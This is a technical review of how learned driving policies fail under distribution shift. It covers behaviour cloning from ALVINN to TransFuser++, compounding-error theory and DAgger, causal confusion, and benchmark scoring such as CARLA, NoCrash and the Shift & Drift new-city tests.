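# Learned Driving Policies under Distribution Shift: Failures, Transfer Learning and Adversarial Domain Adaptation

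## Learned driving policies and distribution shift

A learned driving policy is a function, fitted to data, that maps a car's sensor readings to steering and speed, or to a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. It replaces some or all of the hand-written rules that engineers once used, which proved hard to extend to everything that happens on a road. The training data always come from particular conditions, such as certain cities and seasons, one arrangement of cameras, and one group of drivers. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the car later drives. Conditions that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and conditions that differ from it in some respect that matters are called out-of-distribution. Some policies perform very well in ordinary conditions but very badly in some unusual ones.

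### What a policy takes in and puts out

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. Because the program is differentiable, training can adjust all its parts together to reduce the error in the final plan. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds recorded traffic in a simulator, the policy receives images from several cameras, GPS coordinates and a sparse list of waypoints along the route. It returns either a steering angle with throttle and brake values, or a series of future waypoints that a separate controller converts into those commands. Other policies also use the car's speed or distance readings from LiDAR, a laser scanner.

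The network computes features, which are internal numerical descriptions of the scene, and its last layers map these features to an action. A policy can therefore fail at night because darkness changes the features, even though the last layers would produce the correct action from the daytime features.

The older design splits driving among modules that detect objects, predict their movement and plan what the car should do. The planner receives no images, only a list of objects with their positions, sizes, headings and speeds, usually alongside a map. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners of this kind on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded traffic with its own simulator. PlanT 2.0, one of the policies examined in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), takes the true object positions directly from the simulator. Researchers call such inputs privileged.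 They are useful for diagnosis because they rule out perception errors, such as those caused by poor light at dusk. If a planner with perfect positions fails in a new city, the cause lies in the roads, the traffic or the planner's own decisions. On a real car, the positions come from a perception module, whose errors can also affect the planner.

The simplest way to train either kind is behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to reproduce recorded expert actions. Training looks for the network weights θ that make the following quantity small:

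$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\;\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o),\,a\big)$$

Here *o* is a recorded input, *a* is the expert's action at that moment, π is the policy and ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The expectation is an average over the recording, so an event that fills one frame in 100,000 gets one hundred-thousandth of the weight, however dangerous it is.

### Four kinds of shift

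Kinds of distribution shift are easier to distinguish when the true state of the road (the layout, the other road users, and the car's own position and speed) is separated from what the sensors record. Each kind changes a different link between the state, the recording and the correct action.

In an appearance shift, the scene looks different but the right action is the same. A street's pixels differ between noon and dusk, but its lanes and parked cars are the same, so a driver should drive down it in much the same way.

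A situation shift brings objects, layouts or events that call for behaviour the training data rarely or never contained. Gerstenecker and colleagues include a road completely blocked by trucks or hay bales. The car should stop and wait, but standard data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, seldom show this behaviour. Perfect visibility would not help a policy trained without examples of it.

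In state drift, the car itself moves into situations that are rare in the training data. A crosswind might push it half a metre towards the verge, for example. The human drivers in the training data stayed near the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of steering back from there. The policy's own small errors can have the same effect and then compound. Chen and colleagues call this covariate shift, a term statisticians use more broadly for any change in the input distribution.

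Label shift is a change in how often each action is the right one, P(*a*), while the distribution of scenes that call for a given action, P(*o* | *a*), stays the same. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) reports that the car drives straight in about 75% of the clips in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real driving. A policy trained on such a mixture might then be used on a delivery round through an old town centre, where the route turns at every second junction. Each turn may look just like the turns in the training data, but where an image is ambiguous the policy will favour going straight, which was usually right in training but will often be wrong on this route.

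Real conditions can change both the appearance of a scene and the right action. Fresh snow, for example, whitens the image and lengthens braking distances, so the right speed changes too. When a deer appears in place of a pedestrian, the type of shift is harder to classify. Braking is right in both cases, so if a policy has learned to brake for anything in its path, only the shape is unfamiliar. But if it has learned to brake specifically for pedestrians, its training hasn't covered how to respond to deer. When a policy fails, it therefore helps to determine whether only the scene's appearance changed or the situation and the right action changed as well, because data that fix the first problem may contain nothing about the second.

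### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test feeds recorded images to a policy and measures how far the path it proposes lies from the path the human drove, often as an average distance in metres. The method is inexpensive, uses real images and needs no simulator. Its first weakness is that several paths may be equally good. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where a driver can reasonably merge now or a little later, but the test penalises whichever option the recorded driver did not take.

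The second weakness is more serious for distribution shift. In an open-loop test, the next image comes from the recording regardless of what the policy proposes. If the proposed path is 20 centimetres off, the test counts a 20-centimetre error, but the next frame is still recorded from the human driver's position, so state drift cannot occur.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so its actions change its next inputs. The same 20-centimetre deviation now alters the following image, and the policy must recover from a position it helped to create. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, call the growth of small deviations into failures a snowball effect. Closed-loop tests are more realistic, but they take more computing time and their scores vary from run to run.

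Some tests, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. NAVSIM simulates one proposed path for four seconds against replayed traffic and scores it for collisions and progress. The policy cannot revise its plan during those four seconds, and the other cars do not react to the simulated car.

Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators because it is safer and cheaper than testing on real roads. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and real roads in images, vehicle behaviour and traffic. Simulations built from recorded traffic can also omit road users. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a simulated car that leaves the recorded path may enter an area that was hidden from the original car's sensors. A cyclist in that area would be missing from the simulation, so the policy could drive through the cyclist's position and still appear safe.

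### Driving score, success rate and route completion

Route completion is the percentage of the assigned route that the car covers. The driving score multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction and averages the result over *n* routes:

$$\text{Driving score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

RC is route completion and each *p* is a penalty factor below one. For Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes covering 44 traffic scenarios, Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two.

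The success rate is a stricter measure, the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in the allotted time without any infraction. If a policy completes ten routes, nine of them faultlessly, but hits a pedestrian on the tenth, its driving score is 95 and its success rate is 90%. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports success rates because they expose catastrophic failures that averages can obscure. However, the success rate ignores the severity of infractions, so running a red light and killing a pedestrian each count as one failed route. Route completion alone reveals little on short routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave it out of their results because a car can nearly always finish routes of about 200 metres.

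Scores with the same name are not always comparable. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of the simulator's public competition, replace the product of penalties with

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where *n* counts the infractions of each type and *c* is that type's coefficient, 0.4 for a red light. CARLA's organisers made the change in March 2025 because entrants had learned to stop early on purpose. The arithmetic shows why. Under the old formula, a car that parked halfway with a clean record scored 50, while one that finished the route and ran two red lights scored 49. Under the new formula the second car scores 55.6. Bench2Drive kept the product, but groups using it differ over whether slow driving lowers the driving score or goes into a separate efficiency figure.

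The test software can also do part of the driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards a policy's steering and aims the car at the next target point on the route. This can correct the drift that a closed-loop test should reveal.

nuPlan uses another scheme. A serious safety violation sets the score for a scenario to zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and respect for the speed limit.

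### How a high average hides a low floor

Take an invented policy that succeeds on 99.9% of ordinary trips and on 50% of unusual ones, and let 1% of trips be unusual. Its overall success rate is

$$0.99\times0.999+0.01\times0.50=0.994$$

or 99.4%. Over 100,000 trips the failures fall as follows.

| Trips | Number | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 99.9% | 99 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
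| All | 100,000 | 99.4% | 599 |

Unusual trips make up 1% of the driving but more than 80% of the failures. These trips barely affect the average success rate because it weights each group by its frequency. The average would be 98.9% if the policy failed on every unusual trip and 99.9% if it never failed on one. A second policy that succeeded on 99.4% of both usual and unusual trips would have the same average as this one, but a much higher success rate on unusual trips.

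Small tests are also likely to miss the problem. In 100 trips drawn at random from this mixture, the chance of seeing no failure on an unusual trip is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

The average also depends on the mixture of trips. The same policy's success rate falls to 89.9% in a city where 20% of trips are unusual. A benchmark that gives every scenario equal weight, as Bench2Drive does, makes performance on rare events more visible, but its average describes a mixture of scenarios that no real road has.

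For one commuter making two trips a day, the invented policy would fail on an unusual trip about once in 100 days. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. At that volume, the invented rates, which are not estimates of Waymo's own, would produce 510 unusual trips and 255 failures on them every day, plus about 50 failures on ordinary trips. If unusual trips were a hundred times rarer, the fleet would still have about five a day, with two or three failures. Unusual trips can also come all at once. A snowstorm makes every trip in a city unusual, and the policy would succeed on only 50% of trips that day.

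### Transfer learning and adversarial domain adaptation

Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task or domain to improve its performance on another. A developer might take a network that has learned visual features from millions of general photographs and train it further on driving data, either adjusting the whole network or fitting only new final layers. The first stage needs a large dataset, which may be unrelated to driving, and the second normally needs some labelled examples of the new task. In behaviour cloning, the labels are the expert's actions, so these examples are recordings of someone driving well in the conditions of interest.

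Domain adaptation addresses the case where such recordings are missing for the conditions the policy will face. Chen and colleagues describe it as a type of transfer learning in which the task stays the same and the domain changes, for instance from simulator to road, from day to night or from one camera to another. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, while the target domain, where the policy must work, offers few labels or none. Adversarial domain adaptation trains the model until a second network cannot distinguish source features from target features. Its basic form needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as ordinary night-time footage with no record of what a good driver would have done. The method therefore assumes that the source labels supply the right actions for both domains, which is much more reasonable for a change in light, such as dusk,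 than for a blocked road.

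## Copying human drivers: compounding errors and misleading cues

Behaviour cloning for cars dates to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Over the next three decades, cloned policies moved from a wooded campus path to simulated towns with traffic, but two weaknesses persisted. Small errors carried the car into positions the training data did not cover, and networks relied on cues that predicted the driver's actions without causing them.

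### ALVINN and the off-centre view

In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau describes a network with 29 hidden units that chose among 45 steering curvatures using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse range-finder image. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images because real footage with enough variety would have been hard to collect. The correct curvature for each image was the one that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated images, the network came within two steps of the correct curvature about 90% of the time. On campus, it drove the van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

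The simulated images showed the road from many positions, including off-centre, but they differed from real roads. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that a network trained on gently curving synthetic roads failed on a sharp real curve. Pomerleau therefore began to train the network on live video while a person drove, with the person's steering as the label. Five minutes of driving at about 4 miles per hour was enough to train it.

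As Pomerleau had foreseen in 1988, recordings of human driving did not prepare the network for state drift, so he used software to create examples of steering back to the middle. He shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, moving nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. He then corrected the steering label for each shifted image, so one frame of human driving produced fifteen training examples, covering positions up to 1.75 metres to either side of the driver's line.

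Long straight stretches also caused trouble, because training on them alone would make a network lose what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes, and each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten scenes with the lowest error and five chosen at random. Separate networks trained this way for each kind of road drove the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour on a dirt track, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway.

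The shifting method works because the right steering for a displaced van can be calculated from geometry. It doesn't provide the right steering for situations the driver never demonstrated. At a fork, for instance, the 1988 network could output two widely different directions at once, and its steering swung between them.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly a cloned policy's own errors can affect a trip. Suppose a trip consists of *T* steps, with one decision at each. Every step receives a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible), and the expert's penalty is always 0. On the states the expert visits, the policy disagrees with the expert at step *t* with probability ε*ₜ*, and ε is the average of these probabilities over the trip.

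Until the first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε*ₜ*. Afterwards the car may be somewhere the training data never covered, and a low training error no longer limits what the policy does. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most *T* of them. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement might come gives

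$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T\;=\;T\cdot\varepsilon T\;=\;\varepsilon T^2$$

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10 bad steps per trip. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only ε*T* = 0.1. A policy can reach 10 if all its disagreement falls on the first step, because one trip in ten could then be bad for all 100 steps. If errors are equally likely at every step, and every step after the first error is bad, the expected number is about 5. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the bound.

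These are worst-case figures, and errors compound less on an ordinary road. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading *T* as the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the trip. If a car drifts 20 centimetres and returns within a second, the mistake does not affect the remaining twenty minutes of driving.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. A policy first trains on a recording of the expert driving. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action it should have taken. A new policy trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If a policy steers too close to the edge of the road in one round, the next round's training data include the expert's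 corrective actions.

To see why this helps, take a trip that the expert drives from start to finish and hand its steps over to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds one decision by the policy, after which the expert takes over again. If that decision is wrong, let *u* be the most it can cost, including the expert's recovery. When ε is the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, the total is

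$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

The bound is 0.1 for *u* = 1 and the numbers above. If a wrong action takes up to 20 steps to correct, the bound is 2. If the expert cannot recover, for example because the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to 10.

The result thus requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches and can usually recover from it with few further mistakes. It also requires one policy that fits all the accumulated data with error ε. This may be harder than fitting only the expert's own drives, so the same ε in the two formulas may not be equally hard to achieve. The learning method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to *T*, and its full guarantee includes an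 additional constant that more rounds can shrink.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. A linear controller steered five times a second using a shrunken game image. With ordinary cloning, the kart fell off three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell, who notes that error on held-out data was close to training error, so overfitting was not the cause. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off.

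Collecting data with DAgger on a public road is risky because a partly trained policy drives the car and makes mistakes while a person labels the correct actions. Pomerleau's shifted images avoid that risk but cover only small displacements. Another option is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy in a simulator by rewarding good outcomes.

Later theory has qualified the quadratic result in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can avoid quadratic growth if the class of policies includes the expert and training uses the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. But steering is continuous, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions a smooth, deterministic policy can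 suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the controlled system naturally damps disturbances. This worst case disappears if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, and Pomerleau's shifting achieved something close to that by hand. In their simulations, committing to four or eight actions at a time also reduced errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

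### Cues that predict without causing

A cloned policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong cue for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, while the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. This light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the first network can reach a low training error without responding to pedestrians. When that network drives, it does not brake for them, because the light it learned to rely on comes on only once it brakes.

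The scene and the right action are the same as in the training data, but the link between the light and the action has changed because the policy now controls both. Testing on held-out recordings from the same driver cannot reveal the fault, since the link still holds in them.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for standard control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. They found the same pattern in another group's results from simulated driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also received the car's past positions had a better prediction score (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the policy without history. It also had about twice as many collisions,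 though the counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this case the copycat problem. In most frames a driver repeats the action from a moment earlier, so a policy that does the same scores well until the action has to change. Pomerleau had guarded against a similar fault in ALVINN in 1988. One of the network's inputs was its own previous output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and he fed random values into that input early in training so that the network would not simply copy it.

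To address this, De Haan and colleagues train one network under many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then choose between the hypotheses by letting the resulting policies drive or by asking an expert about states where the policies disagree. This needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but the original recordings are still not enough, because observation alone cannot in general separate a cause from a correlate.

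Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), found that a car's own speed can be a misleading cue, which they call the inertia problem. Their policies receive the speed as well as an image because they could not tell when to accelerate or brake without it. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recorder stores ten frames a second. In about 299 of those 300 frames, the speed is zero and the driver applies no throttle. A policy can therefore predict the driver's actions very well by staying still whenever the car is already still. After stopping at a red light, a car with such a policy may not start again when the light turns green.

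Their partial remedy was to train the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image. This makes the visual features more likely to carry information about motion and free space, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. With this change, fewer cars got stuck, but some still did.

### The NoCrash tests

Codevilla and colleagues built the NoCrash benchmark to measure these failures in CARLA. CARLA's original benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car reached its goal, even if it hit something on the way. In NoCrash, any collision above a fixed force ends the trip and counts as a failure, and the car must also arrive within a time limit. Running a red light does not end a trip unless a collision follows.

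The training data came from one suburban town with 2.9 kilometres of road, in four kinds of weather. A second town and two more kinds of weather were reserved for testing. The three traffic levels (empty, regular and dense) used the same 25 pairs of start and goal points. The expert was a program with privileged information about the scene, so poor demonstrations do not explain the results. The main policy, CILRS, combined a 34-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, with the speed-estimation task. The table gives success rates in per cent for CILRS and its predecessor, CIL.

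| Traffic | CIL, training conditions | CIL, new town and weather | CILRS, training conditions | CILRS, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 79 | 24 | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 60 | 13 | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 21 | 2 | 42 | 24 |

On empty roads, the new town and weather lowered CILRS's completion rate by only seven percentage points. Dense traffic lowered it by 55 points even in the town and weather where CILRS had trained, so unfamiliar scenery cannot explain that loss; the policy had trouble with what other cars and pedestrians did. On the simulator's original benchmark, CILRS had completed 90% of trips with a few moving objects in the new town and weather, and it would have been hard to predict from that result the 24% in dense traffic. Town and weather change together in the table, so it does not show which did more harm.

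The empty-road results are harder to interpret because an otherwise similar policy without the speed-estimation task fell from 92% to 66% when the town and weather changed. Much of what looks like sensitivity to scenery may therefore have been reliance on the speed reading, which became more harmful when the images were less familiar.

All these figures call for some caution, because training results depended heavily on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times with different random seeds, which alter the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. They report that the success rate could change by up to 42% on tasks with traffic. ImageNet pretraining cut their measure of this variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Two policies that differed only in their seed failed in different ways. One often hit other vehicles,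 while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. A small gap between two methods in dense traffic may therefore reflect the seeds.

More data did not reliably help either. Codevilla and colleagues compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, with four seeds for each amount. In most scenarios, the policies trained on 10 hours did best, especially in dense traffic and new conditions. As the amount of data grew, a larger share of trips failed because the car sat still. All 100 hours came from the same small town, so the extra hours added mostly ordinary driving and waiting and few new events. The policies also reacted better to common vehicle models and colours than to rare ones.

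That finding concerns repetitive data and does not show that adding data is useless. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), tripled a training set from several CARLA towns by repeating its routes with different traffic, and the average driving score in unseen towns rose from 54 to 60. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so the model trained on the larger set also received three times as much training. The scores varied by about six points between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

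### Prediction error and safe driving

The experiments with added history show that a policy can predict a driver's actions better but drive worse. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) examined how often offline scores, which are computed from recordings as in an open-loop test, mislead in this way. They produced 82 variants of TransFuser, a policy that combines camera and LiDAR data, by changing its inputs, image network and amount of training, and by randomly removing parts of the network during use. They compared each variant's offline errors with its driving score on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres.

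One offline measure sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts disagreements with the expert. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.22, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that score between policies. A measure that counts steering errors larger than a tenth of the expert's own steering angle had a correlation of 0.56 and accounts for about 31%. Both measures had looked more promising in earlier tests on the simplest CARLA roads.

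Average error can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose one policy's path is always 5 centimetres from the expert's over 10,000 recorded frames. A second policy matches the expert exactly in all but ten frames, where it is 5 metres off because it has failed to detect a pedestrian. The second policy hits the pedestrian, even though its average error is only 0.5 centimetres, a tenth of the first's.

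Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors on frames where the policy is uncertain. They ran each image through the network several times with random parts switched off and used the spread of the outputs as the weight. The error's correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, and to 0.80 when the spread came from several separately trained networks. A correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half the variation unexplained, and a policy can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. In real-world tests with small vehicles, an unweighted error in steering and throttle tracked the driving score better than the weighted version on longer outdoor routes.

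### What later cloned policies repaired

Cloned policies in CARLA now stay on their routes much better than the early theory would suggest, even though they train on fixed recordings. Jaeger and colleagues traced much of this to the target points that recent benchmarks supply, which lie in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart. They trained TransFuser with these points and, separately, with bare commands such as "turn right". In unseen towns, route completion was 84% with the points and 56% with the commands. The expert's path always runs through the target points, so the policy learns to steer towards the nearest one, which brings the car back when errors have carried it out of its lane.

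The habit also causes errors. If the next point lies beyond a bend, the policy may aim straight at it and cut across the opposite lane. Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the network passes image features to its planning layers, to preserve each feature's position in the scene. This cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. They then added images from a second simulated camera, shifted and rotated at random, with labels corrected to match, and the rate fell to 0.10. Pomerleau's 1991 method still worked on a much larger network.

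Collisions with other vehicles were harder to prevent. TransFuser++, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues built from these changes, completed 99% of its route distance in the unseen towns and hit fixed objects only 0.01 times per kilometre. It still hit other vehicles 0.63 times per kilometre, compared with 0.02 for the expert program it learned from. The tests were run below 35 kilometres per hour, with no stationary obstacles in the lane. The target points were also exact, whereas a real car must get them from a map and an estimate of its position, either of which may be wrong.

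## Planners in new cities and under steering disturbances

Either sensing errors or poor decisions could have caused TransFuser++'s collisions with other vehicles. The Shift & Drift benchmark of Canevaro and colleagues tests five planners that receive a map and an object list instead of camera images, so the look of a street can't cause any drop in their performance. One test moves the planners to new cities without retraining, and another disturbs the car's acceleration and steering.

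### New cities from drone recordings

The planners had all been developed on nuPlan, whose recordings come from the United States and Singapore. For the new cities, Canevaro and colleagues converted drone footage from four German cities and San Francisco into nuPlan's format. The footage covers one site in each city. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Munich site as a crowded inner-city street, the Sindelfingen site as a parking area and the Berlin site as a large arterial road. The Stuttgart and San Francisco sites are junctions without traffic lights, and the San Francisco streets are steep. *DeepUrban* (2026), another benchmark built on these recordings, mentions frequent jaywalking in Munich and irregular driving in the Sindelfingen car park.

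Drone footage has no designated test car, so any car in it can serve as the one under test. Canevaro and colleagues cut the footage into overlapping 18-second windows and selected every car that exceeded one metre per second and never overlapped another object. The planner receives three seconds of history and then drives for fifteen. The team discarded scenarios in which a replay of the human driver's path broke the rules or made too little progress, and checked the rest by eye. That left 1,182 scenarios, 490 of them in Sindelfingen. These scenarios are not independent, because one window can supply several of them and neighbouring windows share six seconds of traffic.

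nuPlan can run each scenario in two ways. In non-reactive traffic, the simulator replays all other road users as recorded, so a car behind will not brake if the planner stops where the human did not. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that accelerates towards a desired speed while keeping a gap to the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

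### The five planners

PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, uses hand-written rules. It generates candidate paths from the lane's centre line by varying the speed and sideways offset, simulates each one, and picks the best using a score similar to nuPlan's own.

Three planners learned by imitating human drivers. PlanTF outputs a single path using a transformer, a network that relates each object in the scene to the others. PLUTO proposes several paths, and a rule-based stage borrowed from PDM-Closed helps choose between them. Diffusion Planner starts from a random path and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible human path remains.

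The fifth planner, CaRL, comes from the paper of the same name (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) and was trained by reinforcement learning. Its small network receives a bird's-eye drawing of the scene and outputs acceleration and steering directly, whereas the other four planners output a path for a separate controller to follow.

### Scores in the new cities

The table gives nuPlan scores out of 100 in non-reactive traffic. The familiar scenarios are unseen recordings from the cities in the training data.

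| Planner | Familiar | All new | Sindelfingen | Munich | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
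| Human recording | 96.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

On familiar data, the planners score between 84 and 94, with almost no difference among the top three. In the new cities, they range from 34 to 73. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation learners are brittle outside their training cities, while the reinforcement learner's performance declines less sharply.

The overall averages depend heavily on the Sindelfingen car park, which supplies 41% of the scenarios. CaRL leads PDM-Closed by 24.5 points overall, but by only about 9 without Sindelfingen, and the two score almost the same in Munich. PDM-Closed builds its candidate paths around lane centre lines, which probably works badly in a car park. PLUTO, which shares some of PDM-Closed's rule-based components, also has its lowest score there.

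Diffusion Planner scored 21.5 in Munich, 76% below its score in familiar settings. Canevaro and colleagues attribute the drop to interactions with pedestrians that are missing from nuPlan's training data. Pedestrians are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the planner also scored only 26.6 on the Berlin arterial road. Road layout, traffic density and local driving habits all differ between the sites, and the benchmark's designers leave separating their effects to future work.

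Reactive traffic narrows the gaps between planners. PLUTO's score rises from 36.7 to 63.0, compared with 70.3 for CaRL, and the other three planners score about 50. But reactive traffic also distorts the scores. The human recording's score falls to 71.6 because the simulated cars no longer do what the human driver was responding to. CaRL may also have benefited from training in both kinds of traffic.

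Most of this loss seems to come from situation shift, but the object lists could also contribute. A drone records people whom parked vans would hide from a car's sensors, so the planners receive fuller lists than they trained on, even in scenes that call for ordinary driving.

### Collisions or standing still

nuPlan computes the score for a scenario as

$$\text{Score}=\Big(\prod_i m_i\Big)\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{progress}+4\,\text{speed limit}+2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

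TTC checks the time to collision, which is the time left before the car would hit something if everyone kept moving as they are. The multipliers *m* cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making too little progress. A car that covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance therefore scores zero, so waiting behind a parked van for fifteen seconds gets the same score as hitting a pedestrian.

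The next table shows familiar results from Jaeger and colleagues alongside new-city results from Canevaro and colleagues, again in non-reactive traffic. The figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Planner | No at-fault collision, familiar | No at-fault collision, new | Enough progress, familiar | Enough progress, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 98.1 | 89.3 | 99.1 | 66.7 |
| PlanTF | 94.2 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 52.4 |
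| PLUTO | 97.9 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 52.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 95.9 | 78.9 | 99.9 | 63.3 |
| CaRL | 97.2 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 91.4 |

In the new cities, PDM-Closed had a total score of 48 and CaRL had 73, although they avoided at-fault collisions equally often. The main difference is that PDM-Closed made too little progress in a third of the scenarios, while CaRL did so in fewer than a tenth.

By a rough calculation, PlanTF lost most of its points by standing still. The share of scenarios with too little progress rose by 46 percentage points. If each of these would otherwise have earned PlanTF's usual 84, they account for about 39 of the 50 points it lost, while extra collisions account for about 7. For Diffusion Planner, too little progress accounts for about 33 of the 52 points lost and extra collisions for about 15. These figures may overlap, since some scenarios may fail on both counts. Canevaro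 and colleagues write that imitation learners more often failed in safety-critical ways, while the rule-based planner failed conservatively. That fits Diffusion Planner, but PLUTO avoided collisions about as often as CaRL did and lost most of its points by not moving.

Both planners had far more at-fault collisions in the new cities. PDM-Closed's rate rose from 1.9% of scenarios to 10.8%, and CaRL's rose from 2.8% to 10.8%. In reactive traffic, CaRL's extra progress came with more collisions, in 15.6% of scenarios compared with 9.9% for PDM-Closed.

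### Thresholds and rewards

Canevaro and colleagues loosened several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities. A car may stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and the minimum time to collision is half a second instead of one. They also relaxed the limits on braking, acceleration, jerk and driving against traffic. Under the original limits, the human drivers' paths scored only about 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that had been safe in reality. Some change was therefore reasonable, but 3 metres is more than the width of a car.

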